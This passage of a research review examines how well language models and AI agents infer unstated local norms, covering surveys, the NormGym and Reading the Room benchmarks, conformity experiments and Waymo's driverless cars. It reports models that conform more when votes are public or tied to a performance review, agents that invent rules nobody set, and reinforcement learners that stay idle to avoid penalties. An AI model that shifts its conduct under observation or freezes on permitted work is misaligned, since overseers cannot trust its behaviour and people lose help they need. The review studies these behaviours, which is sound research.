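Within each society, by contrast, the models exaggerated the differences between acts, spreading their ratings 33% to 58% more widely than people did. All four also rated behaviour as less acceptable, on average, than the respondents did. A robot that relied on these estimates would tend to be too strict and too sure which acts are worse than others.

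The models were fairly good at telling which societies object more to kissing and flirting, but poor at the same task for talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity. If so, models are least accurate about the dull rules that people rarely write down, and a care home has many such rules.

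Asking in the local language helped a little, recovering 22% to 69% of the missing variation depending on the model, but the extra variation did not always match the real differences. Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a good test because the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in both. No model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to those they gave for the United States. For the fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was closest and the United States second. But these default estimates were not especially close to the answers Americans gave. A system that isn't told which society it is in may therefore fall back on a stereotype of American norms.

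The models also had trouble estimating how norms had changed over time. For 26 societies, the researchers could compare the survey with one from the early 2000s. They asked each model to estimate the ratings for today and for twenty years ago, then checked whether the estimated change was in the same direction as the change between the surveys. Always guessing that norms had loosened would have been right for 56% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65%, and the other three models were right for 46% to 52%.

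The survey is an imperfect benchmark because its samples were not representative and about 70% of respondents were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 about students, the correlation between its answers and students' answers across societies was still only 0.30. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 on any row of the table, though newer models may do better.

Research on moral values also suggests a Western bias. UMass Amherst (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o estimated overall moral concerns more accurately for Western nations than for others. According to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, models underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations even when researchers used local languages. Moral values are broader than everyday norms, so these results support the general finding of Western bias more than its details.

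### From rules of thumb to unstated rules

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, usually require a judgement or an action instead of a number. They have gradually moved from testing models with verbal questions about norms to testing whether models apply norms unprompted. Li and colleagues list several. Social Chemistry (2020) tests how models reason about rules of thumb that people wrote for everyday situations. NormBank (2023) organises norms by social and cultural setting. EgoNormia (2025) uses video filmed from a participant's point of view. NormAct (2026) gives a model a physical task without stating the relevant norm.

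Several kinds of test could use the example of a queue for snacks in a care home. A test like Social Chemistry could give the model the rule that pushing in is rude, along with a question about a case. One like NormBank could require the model to say whether pushing in is acceptable here, as opposed to at a fire exit. A video test would show the queue without describing it, so the model would have to notice it. In a test like NormAct, the model would have to fetch a snack, and it would pass only if it waited its turn.

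A model can fail the last of these tests even if it could recite the rule. It has to recognise that the people standing near the counter are a queue, remember that queues matter, and put this ahead of taking the shortest path to the snacks. Success on written questions is therefore weak evidence about how a robot would behave. Strimling and colleagues describe the results from Social Chemistry, NormBank and EgoNormia as mixed, with models doing well in structured scenarios but struggling when the answer depends on subtle features of the context.

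They also object that tests of this kind often have one predetermined correct answer, which hides disagreement among people. *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, by Yuan, Tang and colleagues, has this problem in particular. It presents 12,383 questions based on the American school curriculum, ranging from opinions and arguments to culture and laws. A curriculum contains what adults have agreed to teach children, so it leaves out most of what a newcomer to a ward would have to pick up.

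Whatever the format, a model can pass all these tests, like NormAct, by recalling what it read in training.

### Predicting how people will react

Rai, Kuang and colleagues, including Bicchieri, argue in *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) that work on aligning AI has mostly taught models what is acceptable, but that social intelligence also requires anticipating who will enforce a norm and how. A model might expect too much punishment. The Quebec survey by Désilets and colleagues found that people let most breaches pass, but people may write more about the ones that cause a scene.

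Expecting too much punishment could mislead an agent in two ways. It could make the agent too timid, and it could lead the agent to draw the wrong conclusion when nobody objects. Suppose that people openly confront 10% of those who break a rule, and 1% of those who do the same thing where no rule exists. Each time nobody objects, the odds that there is a rule should fall only slightly, to 0.90/0.99, or 91%, of what they were. An agent that wrongly expects confrontations 60% of the time would cut the odds to 0.40/0.99, or 40%. After three unchallenged breaches, the odds should still be at 75% of their starting level, but the agent would have them at 7% and would soon decide that there was no rule.

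### Does a model's conduct depend on expectations?

On Bicchieri's account, an agent that follows a norm should act differently if it learns that others have stopped following the norm, or that they no longer think people ought to follow it. A researcher could test this on a language model by varying the two kinds of information separately, as Bicchieri and Xiao did with people in the dictator game. No study seems to have done quite this, or to have asked models separately for their empirical and normative expectations, and the closest work is on conformity.

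Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, following others because they may know better, from normative conformity, following them to be accepted or to avoid conflict. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests six models for both. The researchers told each model that it was one of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave it a private preference, say for the apple, and reported that a few colleagues preferred the banana. Neither answer is correct, so a model that switches can't simply be deferring to people who got the answer right. The researchers ran each version 120 times and counted how often the model voted with its colleagues.

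They then changed one sentence at a time.

| What the prompt added | Models that followed their colleagues more |
|---|---|
| The vote is public, not secret | 4 of 6 |
| The vote will count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The colleagues have seen the room and noted its walls and lighting | 5 of 6 |

GPT-5.1 reacted strongly to the review but barely to a public vote. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no reaction. Telling the models that they would keep working with the same colleagues also increased conformity in most of them.

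Irrelevant details also affected whom the models followed. Four models were more likely to follow a speaker whom others had supported at earlier meetings. Three were more likely to follow someone who merely wore the same colour shirt as that speaker. In a group of agents, someone who could edit the record of past meetings might therefore steer later votes.

These results show that a model's behaviour can depend on who is watching and what may follow. The expectation here is about how others will react, and nothing in the prompt indicates that anyone thinks one *ought* to vote with the group. A model might also react to the word "review" only because employees in its training text do, which Anagnou and Salge would call an emulated stake. The origin of the stake may not matter much for predicting a robot's behaviour, but it matters to a designer who wants the robot to respond to these residents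 and not to offices in general.

Bito and colleagues also examined one model's internal activity and found that a public vote and better-informed colleagues changed it in different directions, at least in the earlier layers. They take this as a hint that the two kinds of conformity work differently. But the two prompts also contain different words, and that alone could produce the difference in activity.

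Zhu and colleagues found that models switched more readily when the majority was large. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all the models conformed, but ten other participants often had no more influence than five, and in many cases had less. The size of the group mattered less than how close its answer was to the one the model would have given anyway. An agent with this tendency would easily pick up local rules that resembled what it already believed and resist those that didn't, which are the ones it most needs to learn from the group.

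Sanctions could teach it those rules only if it can work out what people objected to. Lloyd and Lewis, writing in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), warn that a sanction may be a mistake or an act of revenge, and propose that an agent should model the punisher's point of view and ask why it was sanctioned. A language model may be able to guess at motives, but if it bases the guess on what people usually resent, it is again relying on knowledge about people in general.

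### From a country to a common room

A model can predict averages well without having any information about a particular place. Suppose residents of two wards rate three acts from 0 to 9, and a model gives both wards the same estimates.

| | Ward A | Ward B | Model's estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting at lunch | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wearing slippers at lunch | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Changing the channel during the quiz show | 1 | 5 | 3 |

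The estimates are exactly the averages of the two wards. They rank the acts correctly for ward A but are wrong about the two rules that set ward B apart, since residents there mind slippers more than channel-hopping. The mean absolute error is 1.33 in each ward. If the test also included seven acts on which the wards agree and the model is right, the error would fall to 0.4. That is lower than any model achieved on the American survey, even though the model still could not identify which ward it was in.

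The results from the 90 societies follow this pattern, with high correlations across scenarios and low ones across societies. The gap is probably wider for wards, offices and online forums, because people write less about differences between wards than about differences between countries.

Average ratings are also a poor guide to enforcement. Members of one forum may find off-topic jokes harmless while the moderators delete every one. Another forum may have a written rule against such jokes that its moderators ignore. Neither a survey of what people find appropriate nor a model that predicted its results perfectly would distinguish the two forums.

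People may also hold a machine to different standards. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people how appropriate each of eleven possible splits of money was when a person chose it and when a language model chose it on someone's behalf. They judged most of the splits less appropriate when the model chose them. If this holds outside the laboratory, a robot that perfectly predicted how residents judge one another could still be wrong about how they would react to the robot.

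General knowledge can still help a newcomer learn a norm faster. In the lawn example, leaving aside the mud, a robot that put the chance of a rule at 1 in 100 had to see seven people go round the lawn before it was at least 95% sure. If it learned from a language model that care homes often have such a rule, and so started at 1 in 4, it would need to see only four. But where there is no rule, the first four people will all go round by chance about once in 120 times, and the first seven only about once in 4,600. The higher starting estimate would therefore help the robot learn faster in a home with the usual rules, but make it far more likely to wrongly infer a rule in a home without them.

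## Tests of language-model agents in communities with unfamiliar rules

Two studies from late 2026 use invented rules, so that a model cannot pass by recalling what it read in training. Li and colleagues' NormGym places a newcomer in a simulated café, while Wynn and colleagues' *Reading the Room* places one in a group that debates exam questions. The studies share some authors, including Gillian Hadfield, but their findings seem to conflict on whether models merely copy what they see.

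### A café with a hidden rule

NormGym is a grid world with ten floor plans, such as a café, a library and a pharmacy. Six to ten agents move around it, each in an orange, green or blue shirt that marks its social group. The newcomer has two goals, for example to reach the counter and then to leave by a certain door. At each step it can move one square or wait. A planning program controls all the other agents.

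One hidden rule applies to every agent. Any agent can break it, but one that does is marked with a red cross for one step. Li and colleagues wrote 50 such rules, in four families.

| Family | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue one step to the left of the counter, then straight back |
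| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom one, blue by the right one |

The newcomer gains 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 20 for each breach of the rule. One breach therefore cancels everything it can gain from its goals. It loses only 10 points for even 100 steps, so a long detour is always better than a breach.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step, the language model writes down its reasoning, its next move, its best guess at the rule and its confidence in that guess. At least one of the other agents does not know the rule either, so the newcomer can see some punishments. The researchers then freeze the last guess and run six new episodes, three in the café and three in another building. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the rule. The newcomer passes only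 if it reaches both goals without breaking the rule, which Li and colleagues call joint success.

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in other buildings | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% |
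| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could follow nearly all the rules once it knew them, so most of its failures came from not having learned them. The models were still fairly good at following the rules they had learned when they were in a new building.

The gap between the top two models is less certain. Each model learned each rule only once, and every test of a rule used the same fixed guess about it, so the percentages are based on 50 guesses per model. The two also had different strengths. Claude Opus 5 passed 67% of the café episodes about queues and GPT-5.6 Sol only 21%, but Sol did better on rules about sharing out doors, seats and space.

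People reached 88% when Li and colleagues counted only the best result for each rule. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 rules, so about four people tried each rule. If everyone had a 41% chance of succeeding at any rule, the best of four would succeed 88% of the time. The figure therefore shows that people can learn most of these rules, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check, but not that an average person would beat Claude Opus 5.

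Li and colleagues also trained reinforcement learners, a separate one for each rule. Without penalties for breaches or collisions, these agents almost always reached their goals in the café, but they usually broke the rule on the way. With the penalties, they reached only 11% to 16% of their goals, depending on the type of network. They waited on more than half of their steps and never moved in about a fifth of the episodes, so a care robot trained this way might avoid offending people by doing nothing.

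### What changed the models' minds

Li and colleagues tracked the models' guesses over time by having GPT-5.6 Sol grade each one from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the true rule. Thirty people checked a sample of the grades and agreed with about 70% of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the newcomers kept breaking the rule and receiving crosses.

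The guesses improved most after the newcomer broke the rule, less after it saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. The human participants mostly said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes. The difference matters in a care home, because a robot that has to break each rule before learning it will annoy many people.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. In that time, other agents made 173 such moves and none received a cross. Every breach in NormGym brings a cross, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to refute the belief, but Sol gave it up only when it received a cross itself. Sol may have expected patchy enforcement, as in the Quebec survey by Désilets and colleagues, but even if the group punished only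 one breach in ten, 173 breaches in a row would go unpunished only about once in 80 million times.

Some of this imbalance may come from how NormGym presents the evidence. It describes the newcomer's own violations in the text prompt and records them in the newcomer's memory, but it marks another agent's violation only with a small cross in one picture. The memory covers the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps at which the newcomer was sanctioned, but does not list other agents' sanctions. A model that reads text better than pictures would learn mainly from its own mistakes, even if it would also learn from other agents' mistakes when it noticed them. Including every agent's sanctions in the text would show how much the presentation matters.

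*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) also found that language models gain little from watching others, but for a different reason. In its experiments, groups of ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs. A simple algorithm earned more when it could see what its peers chose. Three fairly small language models showed no clear gain for the same amount of computation. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, copied well, since 93% of the time the copied option was better than the best one the agent had found alone. But once these agents could see good options, they largely stopped looking for better ones. The models relied too much on what their peers did, whereas the NormGym newcomers hardly used it.

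### Training a small model to learn rules

Li and colleagues then tried to teach this ability to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They used 33 rules for training and kept 17 from the same families for testing. One version practised picking the rule from a list, another choosing a permitted move, and a third judging whether another agent's move broke the rule. A fourth practised both choosing moves and judging them.

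| What the model practised | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Joint success on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% |
| Picking the rule | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choosing a permitted move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judging others' moves | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0% |
| Moves and judgements | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model clearly learned the exercises, but the skill barely carried over to the café. The 13.7% success rate is seven successes in 51 episodes, three for each of the 17 rules. The version trained to judge others judged four out of five moves correctly when asked, but failed every episode in which it had to find the rule and act on it. None of the training made the models noticeably better at revising their guesses after watching others. A larger model might benefit more, and Li and colleagues list this model's size as a limitation.

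### A debate group that stops answering

*Reading the Room* places a newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, in a group with two members that run on GPT-5 nano. They discuss each of 50 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The members know the group's rule and always follow it. If the newcomer's latest message also follows the rule, they share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. If not, each replies "No response." The newcomer only watches at first, then takes part more and more as the questions go on.

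Wynn and colleagues used 48 rules about how to write a message. They adapted 38 from the kind of instructions people give chatbots, such as including a lightning emoji, writing fewer than 30 words or using "true" exactly twice. The other ten involve made-up words. For example, one rule is that every message must begin with "gramblix", and another is that "drendal" must replace "and".

The simplest newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates. It hardly ever followed the rule, even when Claude Sonnet replaced the small model, and it got fewer than 30% of the questions right. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that an agent needs a separate component for learning norms.

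That conclusion seems too strong, because nobody told this newcomer that there was a rule. It was instructed only to find a constructive way to get the others talking again if they avoided discussion. A person who met with silence three times in a row would probably begin to wonder what they were doing wrong, so the models did miss something. But the components that Wynn and colleagues added also came with new instructions and usually a stronger model. It would have been fairer to compare them with a newcomer that had the same memory and one extra sentence telling it that the group might have an unstated rule.

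### Four ways to infer the rule

Each added component, or module, rewrites the newcomer's message before the members see it.

| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match the patterns in the members' conversations |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the rule in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to fit |
| Contrastive | Compares the members' messages with those of the newcomer that got no answer, then describes the rule and rewrites |
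| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the rule to be and how firmly that member enforces it, then describes the rule and rewrites |

Direct Edit, which never states a rule, did best, with the newcomer following the rule about 61% of the time. The model that ran the module mattered at least as much as the module's design. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano averaged about 35%. Infer + Edit varied most between models, with 63% for Gemma and 6% for Qwen.

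The type of rule also made a large difference. Newcomers included a required check mark 79% of the time, but followed a rule to use "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time. To follow the second rule, a model has to notice that members never use the word once or three times, and then count its own uses. These results don't show whether a model failed to learn a rule or failed to carry it out. Li and colleagues separated the two by telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule. Some differences have no obvious explanation. Using Direct Edit, Qwen followed a rule to begin its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same rule with "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

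The Theory of Mind module comes closest to what Bicchieri's account requires, because it forms beliefs about other agents' beliefs. In a smaller experiment with Qwen and six rules, it followed the rule 20% of the time, compared with 2% for Infer + Edit. When Wynn and colleagues had it also estimate what each member thought about the newcomer, such as whether the newcomer knew the rule, the figure rose only to 21%. An agent probably gains little from knowing what others think of it when the rule concerns emojis and word counts and the members always react in the same way. It might gain more on a ward, where residents may forgive a newcomer for something they would hold against a nurse.

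### Copying the members' quirks

In a further experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that nobody enforced and counted how often the newcomer copied them. For example, the rule might require a lightning emoji, while one member also had a habit of adding a star.

The combinations of module and model that followed the rule best also copied the most habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The modules that used refusals copied habits somewhat less. In one case, the Theory of Mind module found the lightning rule but also treated a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as required. It invented a use for each, such as stars for the minor points in a list. In another case, the rule required a star, but the Contrastive module identified "velmish" as the requirement.

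Copying everything is a reasonable policy here, because adding a star takes no effort and a message that includes everything will satisfy any rule that only requires it to include something. The earlier rule of thumb for a care robot, to copy unexplained steps when they take little effort, would lead to the same behaviour. The false descriptions are more worrying, because a newcomer that believed them would expect the group to shut out anyone who omitted the star, and might do so itself once it became an established member.

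These members react the same way every time, so the newcomer could have found the feature that mattered by testing half of the candidates at a time, as the care robot could with the resident's sigh. None of the modules plans such experiments. The Theory of Mind module also received the members' messages without the speakers' names, so it could not easily detect that a habit belonged to one member, though it could still have detected that half the messages lacked the star.

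Wynn and colleagues then tested what happened when copying used up much of the space for an answer. They limited the newcomer to 200 words, told both it and the module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, which alone takes up more than half the limit, or setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. Keupp and colleagues found that preschool children copy fewer useless actions when copying has a drawback for them, but the models did not seem to become more selective. With nearly all the combinations, the newcomer gave fewer correct answers and followed the rule less. With Gemma 4 31B, both measures fell by more than half.

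Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying, partly because the combinations that had copied most before also lost the most performance. This is plausible, but a fall in performance is indirect evidence. The members' sonnets also made the conversations longer and harder to read, which could have kept even a model that copied none of them from noticing the rule.

### Whether the two studies disagree

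Li and colleagues also tested for imitation, and their result looks quite different. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. Sol still passed every episode for six of the rules, and it never mistook the habit for the rule. It did worse on the other two, each of which forbade a certain door. In one, it interpreted the pauses as queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

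| | Extra habits in NormGym | Extra habits in *Reading the Room* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 3 4B, with GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B in the module |
| Who had the habit | All the other agents | Individual members |
| Sign of a breach | A cross, immediately after one move | Silence, after a whole message |
| What the researchers counted | Episodes passed, and whether the model named the habit as the rule | Messages that contained any of the habits |

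The difference in models is an obvious possible explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than any model that ran the modules. But in the debates, the combinations that followed the rule better also copied more, so greater ability had not made them more selective, at least up to the size of Gemma 4 31B. Selectivity may appear only in much stronger models, but nobody seems to have tested Sol in the debate group.

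The signals also differ in how narrowly they locate a mistake. A cross in NormGym follows a single move, so the newcomer has few possible mistakes to consider, whereas silence in the debate applies to a message of perhaps a hundred words, any of which could be at fault.

The instructions explain some of the copying too. Direct Edit is prompted to make the newcomer's message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, and a member's star is one of those patterns. In NormGym, the model is prompted to infer the rule the group is following. But the Contrastive module was instructed to find the simplest rule that explained the refusals, and it still copied habits.

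The biggest difference is probably what the researchers counted, since NormGym's test would have missed most copying. For the rules about how and when to move, the extra habit was to leave by a particular door. The newcomer's task specified which door to use, so it could not copy the habit without failing. For the other rules, the habit was to pause after every move. A newcomer that copied the pauses would arrive later but still pass if it reached both goals within 100 steps. Sol's perfect scores therefore show that the habits did not stop it from learning the rule, but it may still have copied the pauses.

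When Li and colleagues examined the models' final guesses after the 200 steps, their results were much closer to those of Wynn and colleagues. They split each guess into separate rules and compared these with the true one. Of the rules that Claude Opus 5 stated, 43% were not implied by anything in the task or the true rule, and another 29% repeated its instructions. Only 34% of the rules that GPT-5.6 Sol stated were even partly correct. In one run, Opus correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of, none of which the group required. The Bayesian learner that Oldenburg and Tan built had the same weakness, since only a third of the norms it accepted were in force.

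Both studies support the view that models often find the real rule but also infer rules that don't exist. This hardly lowers their NormGym scores, because a newcomer can avoid a harmless corner and still reach the door. The same mistake would matter more in a care home, where a robot that wrongly treated several areas as off limits might take a long way round to a resident who had fallen, or fail to reach her at all.

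### What scripted members leave untested

In both studies, the rule stays the same throughout and the members punish every breach, so a newcomer never has to notice that a rule has lapsed. NormGym also freezes the newcomer's belief before the tests, which means a model that never revised its first correct guess would get a perfect score. Such a model would do badly on a ward where the rules changed every few months.

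The members in NormGym also have no views of their own. They do not explain a rule, make allowances for a beginner or disagree about what the rule is, and the newcomer cannot ask them about it. Each community has one rule, whereas a care home has many, some of which conflict. Some of NormGym's rules do treat the three shirt colours differently, which is a first step towards rules that depend on a person's role.

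Neither test requires the newcomer to enforce rules. Li and colleagues include sanctioning others in their definition of normative competence, but their newcomer can only move or wait. The training exercise in which a model judges other agents' moves comes closest to enforcement, but the model never had to decide whether to object.

Scripted tests also assign the newcomer to a group, but AI agents that can choose their group may not need to adapt at all. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which covers more than 21,000 cases of an agent arriving in an online community of AI agents, found that newcomers tended to post where the style already resembled their own. A care robot can't choose its group in this way, because it has to work on whichever ward buys it.

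### Whether newer models would do better

Nobody seems to have published results from either test with newer models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol already had successors when Li and colleagues published their results, and other tests with hidden rules suggest that the scores may soon be out of date.

One of these is ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to figure out how unfamiliar visual games work by playing them. Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and The Decoder reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The games have no community, so a model could master them and still ignore what other agents do. But at least some of this progress probably carries over to finding a hidden rule in a café.

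How a test stores a model's earlier steps can affect the score as much as the choice of model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the set-up preserved its earlier reasoning. NormGym's ten-step memory is much closer to the first set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked 173 counterexamples over 56 steps, but its memory held only about thirty of them at any time. One should have been enough to reveal the mistake, but a longer memory might well raise the scores.

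Progress looks slower on a set of text games with deliberately odd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) let models play each game five or ten times and averaged their best scores on a common scale. Claude Opus 5 scored 74.5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, 80.1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 and GPT-6 Astra 76.2. The best human players still did slightly better, at 84.3.

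These games also cast doubt on whether an agent needs a special module to learn rules from memory. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the full record of earlier games worked better than any method that turned the record into lessons, although with Claude Opus 5 two of those methods scored higher. The lessons could also be wrong. After one combination of ingredients failed in a game about making gems, one method produced a lesson to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. A care robot that kept only the lesson it drew from Monday's reprimand would have no way to discover on Tuesday that the lesson was wrong.

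## Deployed systems among people with their own norms

In NormGym, a red cross appears within one step after every norm violation. On a real street or forum, people may honk, delete a message, complain to a newspaper or do nothing, and often nobody records what the machine does next. Most of the public record is about driverless taxis and the software agents that contribute to open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and, traditionally, propose changes.

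### Cars that were too polite

For years the driverless taxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, were among the most cautious drivers in San Francisco. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a passenger, Jennifer Jeffries, whose taxi once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. A human driver would probably have gone round it, and Jeffries stopped taking Waymos downtown.

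Waymo's engineers then changed the software, and SFist (2025) reported that the cars had begun to roll forward at a crosswalk once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Most human drivers do this, although it technically breaks the rules. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, argued that an assertive driver is more predictable because it does what others on the road expect. In Bicchieri's terms, this is an argument about empirical expectations. Another Waymo manager, Chris Ludwick, told Bindley that passive cars disrupt traffic and that the company needed "confidently assertive" ones to expand in such a busy city.

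Residents disagreed about the result. Jeffries now takes Waymos downtown. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, was startled when a car accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. Cossette Drossler makes rolling stops herself and doesn't want to wait behind a car that halts completely on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk. These three opinions may not represent those of most residents. Waymo said the new behaviour had made its cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

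The change also seems to have been incomplete. Ludwick said in 2025 that the cars would now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. But *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymos held up behind a van on one San Francisco street, apparently because of a double solid line. One video can't show how often this happens. Still, cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at once, whereas at least one of 23 human drivers would probably have gone round.

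### Breaking the law and breaking a custom

A car that rolls forward at a crosswalk breaks the letter of the law to follow a custom, but driverless cars have also broken the law without that excuse. In September 2025, police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo after seeing it make a U-turn beside a no-U-turn sign. An operator apologised through a speaker and promised that the company would look into the incident. At the time, California police could not cite a car without a driver. EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* reported that a law due in July 2026 would make operating companies liable for their cars' traffic violations.

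The "traffic break" is harder to classify. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a California police car joins the freeway with its lights on and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Hogan had never heard of this before moving to the state, but slowed down anyway because the officer probably did not want to be passed. In November 2026 a Waymo tried to get past one. Drivers have a legal duty to obey the police, but they need local knowledge, or a good guess, to recognise the weaving as an order.

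California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the department cited this incident and another in which three of the cars had entered an active construction zone. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already paused freeway service in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones, but that work had not been enough. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On 20 November it issued a recall, delivered as a software update, that covered closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand.

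### Whether anyone hears the horn

Informal sanctions have a less certain effect. *In San Francisco, robotaxis navigate more than just steep streets* (Tech Brew, 2023) describes a reporter's ride in a Waymo that was still turning across a lane when the traffic there began to move. Other drivers honked, and one raised a middle finger. In *Honking at Waymos*, Plocek (2026) recalls sitting outside a restaurant when a Waymo blocked the street to let passengers out. A driver honked, and a diner called out that the Waymo had no driver to hear it.

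Plocek sides with the driver and assumes that the honk reaches the company as a sign of annoyance, much as Vinitsky and colleagues imagined. Plocek's evidence is that Waymos honk at each other, but this doesn't show that they can hear honks. A parking ticket may be no more effective. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that one Waymo drove around the city with a ticket still stuck to its windshield. The fine might reach the company, but nothing suggests that the ticket affected how the car parked next. In Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, a woman spent 50 minutes behind two motionless Waymos and finally called the police because there was no driver to complain to.

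In these accounts, the company made all the documented changes to its cars' conduct, and none describes a car that changed its conduct because of how people around it reacted. In London, Waymo began making changes before it carried any passengers. Waymo (2026) says that local professionals first drove its cars for tens of thousands of miles, which allowed engineers to train the software in a simulated London. Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, reports that sirens and flashing lights mean different things in different cities, and that a car can query a remote operator if it cannot determine whether a person waving it through a red light has the authority to do so.

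Waymo is also collecting data on where people like to get out. At one London pub, some passengers want to be dropped at the front door and others a block away, depending on the time of day. The company trains its models on such data, and of the systems in these accounts, this one comes closest to learning local habits from local people. But the data covers what passengers want, and the drivers stuck behind the car may want something else, as they did outside Plocek's restaurant.

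Residents of Shoreditch, in east London, complained that Waymos kept reversing down their narrow street during overnight tests. The cars now avoid the street. The company said this was because it had enough data from the area, so it is unclear whether the complaints made any difference.

All of these cases concern one company, and most come from around San Francisco. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week without a human driver, according to Koopman, so a handful of incidents gives almost no indication of how often the cars offend people. Journalists also have little reason to write about cars that follow local norms.

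### What Reddit's moderators remove

Online communities leave a fuller record. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) studied Reddit, which has more than a million forums, each with its own volunteer moderators. The study used 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large forums over ten months, all written before language-model agents existed.

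For each forum, they trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that its moderators had left up. This resembles the sanction learner of Vinitsky and colleagues, but with real moderators. They then ran all 2.8 million comments through all 100 classifiers to estimate whether each forum would have removed comments posted elsewhere. Finally, they grouped forums whose classifiers agreed, and three people read sampled comments to work out which norm each had broken.

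| Where the norm holds | Examples of comments that break it |
|---|---|
| Most of the forums | Personal attacks, racist or homophobic abuse, criticism of the moderators |
| Some groups of forums | Personal anecdotes, comments that only say thanks or acknowledge a good point |
| A single forum | School-level explanations of new discoveries, on a science forum |

A language model would probably predict that forums forbid racist abuse, but it would be less likely to predict that a forum could delete its comment for politely saying "thank you, good point". Often it could not look this up, because about half of Reddit's forums had no written rules, and most of the norms Chandrasekharan and colleagues found matched no written rule. A follow-up, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), labelled over 40,000 removed comments by the norm each had broken, but covered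 only eight norms that hold across most of the site.

Removals can also mislead an agent about which comments broke a norm. Nearly a quarter of the removed comments in the original collection were replies to other removed comments. Moderators often delete such replies along with the comment above them, so Chandrasekharan and colleagues left them out. An agent whose reply was deleted for this reason could look for a mistake in it when there was none.

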